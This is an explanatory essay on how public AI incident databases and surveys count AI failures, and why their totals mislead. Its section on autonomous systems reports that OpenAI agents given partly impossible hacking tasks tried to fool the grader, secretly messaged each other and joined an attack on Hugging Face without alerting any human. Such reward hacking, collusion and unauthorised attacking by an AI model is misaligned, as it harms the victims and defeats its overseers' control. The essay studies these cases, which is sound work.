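AI companies count only what happens in their own products. People who want a figure for the whole economy usually use public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports. In late 2026, the largest database had about twelve times as many entries as the best-known one, mainly because the two count different things.

### How the databases count

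Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. An incident can be as small as one fake photograph or much larger, such as San Francisco's lawsuit against 16 websites over deepfake pornography, which the AIID lists as a single incident with two reports.

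The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models for most of the work of compiling its database of AI incidents and hazards, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into *incidents*, which caused harm, and *hazards*, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, another model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

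Warnings and product announcements can therefore count as hazards. Of the 17 newest entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 2 December 2026, six were hazards. They included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset value, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Two of the other 11 entries seem to cover the same attack on Canadian government networks, and one of these also covers a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. None of the 17 was about a model inventing facts by mistake, a discriminatory decision or a security tool blocking legitimate users.

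The monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become separate entries. A lawsuit that makes the news when it is filed, ruled on and settled could therefore count three times, unless the merging step combines the entries.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label them by cause, type of risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

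| Collection | What one entry is | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident with one or more reports | Numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | A news event that caused harm or plausibly could | About 19,533 (December 2026) |
| MIT tracker | An AIID incident with added labels | 1,600 (November 2026) |

Public summaries often mix these units. Globaia's *Already Happening*, an online catalogue of AI harms, lists over 5,000 entries for the AIID, which is presumably its number of reports. It also lists over 1,700 entries for MIT's AI Risk Repository, which collects possible risks that researchers have described and contains no incidents.

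### What the rising totals reflect

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026. The previous roundup listed 109, the one before it 108, and the one for August to October 2025 listed 101. But Atherton, who researches incidents for the database, warns that clusters in the list partly reflect what he chose to look for. After seeing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern that small country. Some of the incidents also happened years before they were added, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

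Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. These figures are provisional because the database keeps adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

The OECD's monitor listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in mid-July 2026 and about 19,533 in early December. In September, the total on its page fell from 17,629 to 17,048 in three days, possibly because the OECD is relabelling its older entries. The monitor had 18,935 entries around 10 November and grew by about 27 a day after that, compared with fewer than two a day for the AIID from May to July.

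The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is reassuring only if AI news grows in step with the use of AI. A year with many product launches and stock offerings would lower the share even if no product became safer.

### Where the three failures appear

The totals cover every kind of AI harm, including intentional harm. Hoffmann sorted AIID incidents by six mechanisms. In three, someone intends harm and builds a harmful system (such as an app that makes fake nude images), misuses a harmless one or attacks one. The three unintentional mechanisms are *AI failures*, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output; *failures of human oversight*; and *integration harm*, in which a system works as intended but causes harm where it is used. Her examples of integration harm include ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Its alerts sent Chicago's police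 out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

Fabrication, discrimination and wrongful blocking fall under several of these mechanisms. In the Mata case, an AI failure produced the fake court decisions and a failure of oversight let them into court. A programmed age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup would probably be harm by design. When a website's owner sets a bot filter's cut-off so strictly that it blocks legitimate visitors, integration harm is the closest fit, because the filter worked as configured.

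Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses the same database, but an earlier version put only 22% of incidents under system safety, failures and limitations, and 35% under malicious actors. For 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors was 57%. Much of the difference probably comes from the categories. Hoffmann could assign several mechanisms to one incident and counted biased output as an AI failure. The tracker allows only one category per incident and has separate ones for discrimination and misinformation, so a racially biased score might not appear under failures. The share of failures can also fall while their number rises, if deepfake scams are added to the database even faster.

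The tracker's severity ratings are even less reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eight language models then did the same task. After the researchers rewrote part of the instructions, the best model agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers had based the new instructions on the models' mistakes with the same ten incidents, so a fair test needs new incidents. They plan a larger study.

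The titles in Atherton's latest list also allow a rough count. He grouped 19 of the 148 incidents as failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records, and most of these involve false citations or quotations. Three titles concern false matches or possible discrimination: two wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and a claim that Meta's layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. Two others concern wrongful blocks. In one, the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. In the other, an AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to a company's web domains being blocked.

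The list badly undercounts even fabrication, the most visible of the three failures. It has 11 court cases involving fabricated content, while Charlotin's database of court rulings has 435 for April to June alone.

Wrongful blocking is almost certainly the least visible of the three failures. An invented citation stays on file, and a rejected job applicant has a decision to complain about. Someone whose file is quarantined usually calls the help desk and gets it back, and no reporter hears of it. The Discord case involved thousands of people but counts as one incident, the same as one lawyer's false citation.

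Incident definitions exclude other cases. The OECD's requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, so a delayed email would rarely qualify. Its definition of AI also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which arguably excludes the hand-written detection signatures behind many false alarms. Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to slides published by NIST on MIT's risk research.

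### A doubled count with half the failure rate

The number of reported incidents depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails and what share of the failures people report. Suppose an AI tool has 10 million uses in a year, one use in 1,000 fails, and 1% of the failures reach a database. The database then has 100 incidents for that year. If it has 200 for the next year, a change in any of the three factors, or in more than one, could explain the increase.

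| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Second year, much more use | 40 million | 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Second year, more reporting | 20 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Second year, worse tool | 10 million | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |

With much more use, the failure rate is half what it was in the first year, but the number of failures doubles because the tool is used four times as often. With more reporting, the failure rate also halves and the number of failures stays the same. The tool has become less reliable only in the bottom row. An incident database contains only the last column, so its readers can't tell which of these happened.

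Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries for lessons on matters such as when to require reports and how to collect reports of near misses. Mandatory reporting would probably raise the share of failures that become known and keep that share more stable. Calculating a failure rate would also require companies to report how often people used their systems.

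### What organisations report

Surveys can pick up failures that never reached the press. For *The state of AI in 2025*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries online in June and July 2025. Of those whose organisations used AI, 51% said it had led to at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported a consequence of AI inaccuracy. EY, another firm that sells advice on AI, surveyed 975 senior executives at large companies the same year. It found 99% of the companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 53% had encountered biased outputs.

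The firms asked different people about different things, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. EY's list of risks included breaking AI regulations and missing sustainability goals, and a company that lost $1,000 counted towards the 99% just like one that lost $10 million. Because nearly every company answered yes, the answer also can't help distinguish well-run companies from badly run ones.

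An organisation's chance of reporting "at least one" problem depends heavily on its size. If one use in a million causes a problem that managers notice, a firm with 1,000 uses a year has a 0.1% chance of noticing one, while a firm with five million uses of equally reliable AI has a chance above 99%. So although McKinsey's 51% is good evidence that inaccurate AI is a common experience for businesses, it can't be converted into a failure rate. Managers also don't know about every failure, and would rarely hear from an applicant their software had wrongly rejected. Neither survey published a figure for security tools that blocked legitimate work.

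Some widely quoted figures measure something other than AI failures. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, begins an article on AI failures with an S&P Global finding that organisations scrap 46% of AI projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. A company may drop a project because it costs too much, and a project that never launches usually harms nobody. Exponent also cites 1,200 "real-world AI failures" from the MIT tracker, although the tracker listed 51% of its incidents as intentionally caused.

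### Broken products or ordinary failures?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argue that debates about AI too often assume that the products work. People ask whether it is ethical to use a crime-prediction system, for example, before anyone has shown that it can predict crime. The paper traces failures to impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, unexpected conditions after launch and false claims by sellers. It suggests applying ordinary consumer protection and product liability law to products that don't work as advertised. It also supplies the best argument for treating faulty products as the main AI risk, though it doesn't rank them against every other danger. They already harm people, and would continue to do so even without further advances in AI.

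Rotterdam's welfare model, which seems to have been little better than guessing, fits this argument well. Hoffmann similarly concludes from 89 AI failures that organisations keep using AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve. However, a collection of failures can't show what share of products fail. A better test would be to pick products in use at random and compare their results with the sellers' claims. If most performed as promised, the argument would be much weaker.

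It also does not easily account for harm from systems that work as intended. The American health score predicted costs, as its designers wanted, and still put sick black patients at a disadvantage. Raji and her colleagues could fairly reply that choosing to predict costs was itself a design failure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more confident that institutions can cope. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to spread. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for companies, courts and regulators to adapt, and accidents to become rarer through the usual mix of liability, regulation and better engineering. They still take discrimination and job losses seriously, and consider these harms more important than the catastrophes many AI researchers fear.

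If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, failures per use should fall once an error is well known, and organisations should stop faulty systems sooner than they used to. Some of the cases support their view. Cloudflare changed how it sends out updates after its 2025 outage, and Anthropic loosened its biology filter within two months of launch. The Dutch benefits office is a counterexample, since it ran its model for more than six years and many parents were still waiting for damages in 2026. It would be strong evidence against their view if familiar errors kept returning at the same rate in organisations that had ample opportunity to learn from them.

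### Warnings about more autonomous systems

Ajeya Cotra worries more about what AI failures suggest about future systems. She was one of three outside researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Globaia, OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which 30 to 40% of the targets could not be hacked in the required way. These impossible tasks led the agents to look for a way to fool the grader. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. Across roughly 1,300 transcripts, a few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

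Cotra wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure there would be another warning as clear before it was too late. Her percentage is an impression, though she had read the transcripts.

The attack also differed greatly from an invented citation, since a chatbot's making up a court case involves no attempt to get round anyone's controls. The two may still have related causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" reward models for guessing, and a test full of impossible tasks creates a similar incentive for an agent to cheat.

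A more modest version of the argument does not assume that AI agents scheme. An ordinary mistake does more damage when the system that makes it can also act, as when the models in Barnes's simulated network cut off harmless computers. On both versions, failures should become more serious as companies give AI longer tasks and more freedom. Researchers could check this by running successive models through the same realistic tasks and counting unauthorised actions, attempts at concealment and harmful mistakes. More cases of fake citations would hardly strengthen or weaken Cotra's reading, but it would be much less convincing if all three counts fell steadily in newer models and the models could not tell that they were in a test.

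### The comparison with human decisions

A failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people would have made the same mistake. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the health-score study, argued in a 2019 New York Times article that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Years earlier, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers thousands of invented résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got more replies. The experiment took months and gave them no way to correct any employer's judgement. With the health score, he and his colleagues could examine tens of thousands of results and then help design a replacement.

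In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Mullainathan and four colleagues estimated that a predictive model could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The estimates came from simulations, and real judges might ignore the model or follow it only when it recommended jail.

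Two other comparisons support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Online volunteers' predictions had a racial gap much like that of COMPAS, and Dutch parents were about as likely to become recognised victims whether the model or a rule of thumb had picked them.

The argument does not carry over to every failure, since lawyers rarely invented court cases before ChatGPT. A faulty model can also repeat one mistake in every application it scores, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only his own files. The most convincing evidence would come from introducing software in randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest on how many errors they made, whom the errors harmed and how easily people could get them corrected. If the offices with software did better on all three, a list of the software's failures would be a poor reason to remove it.
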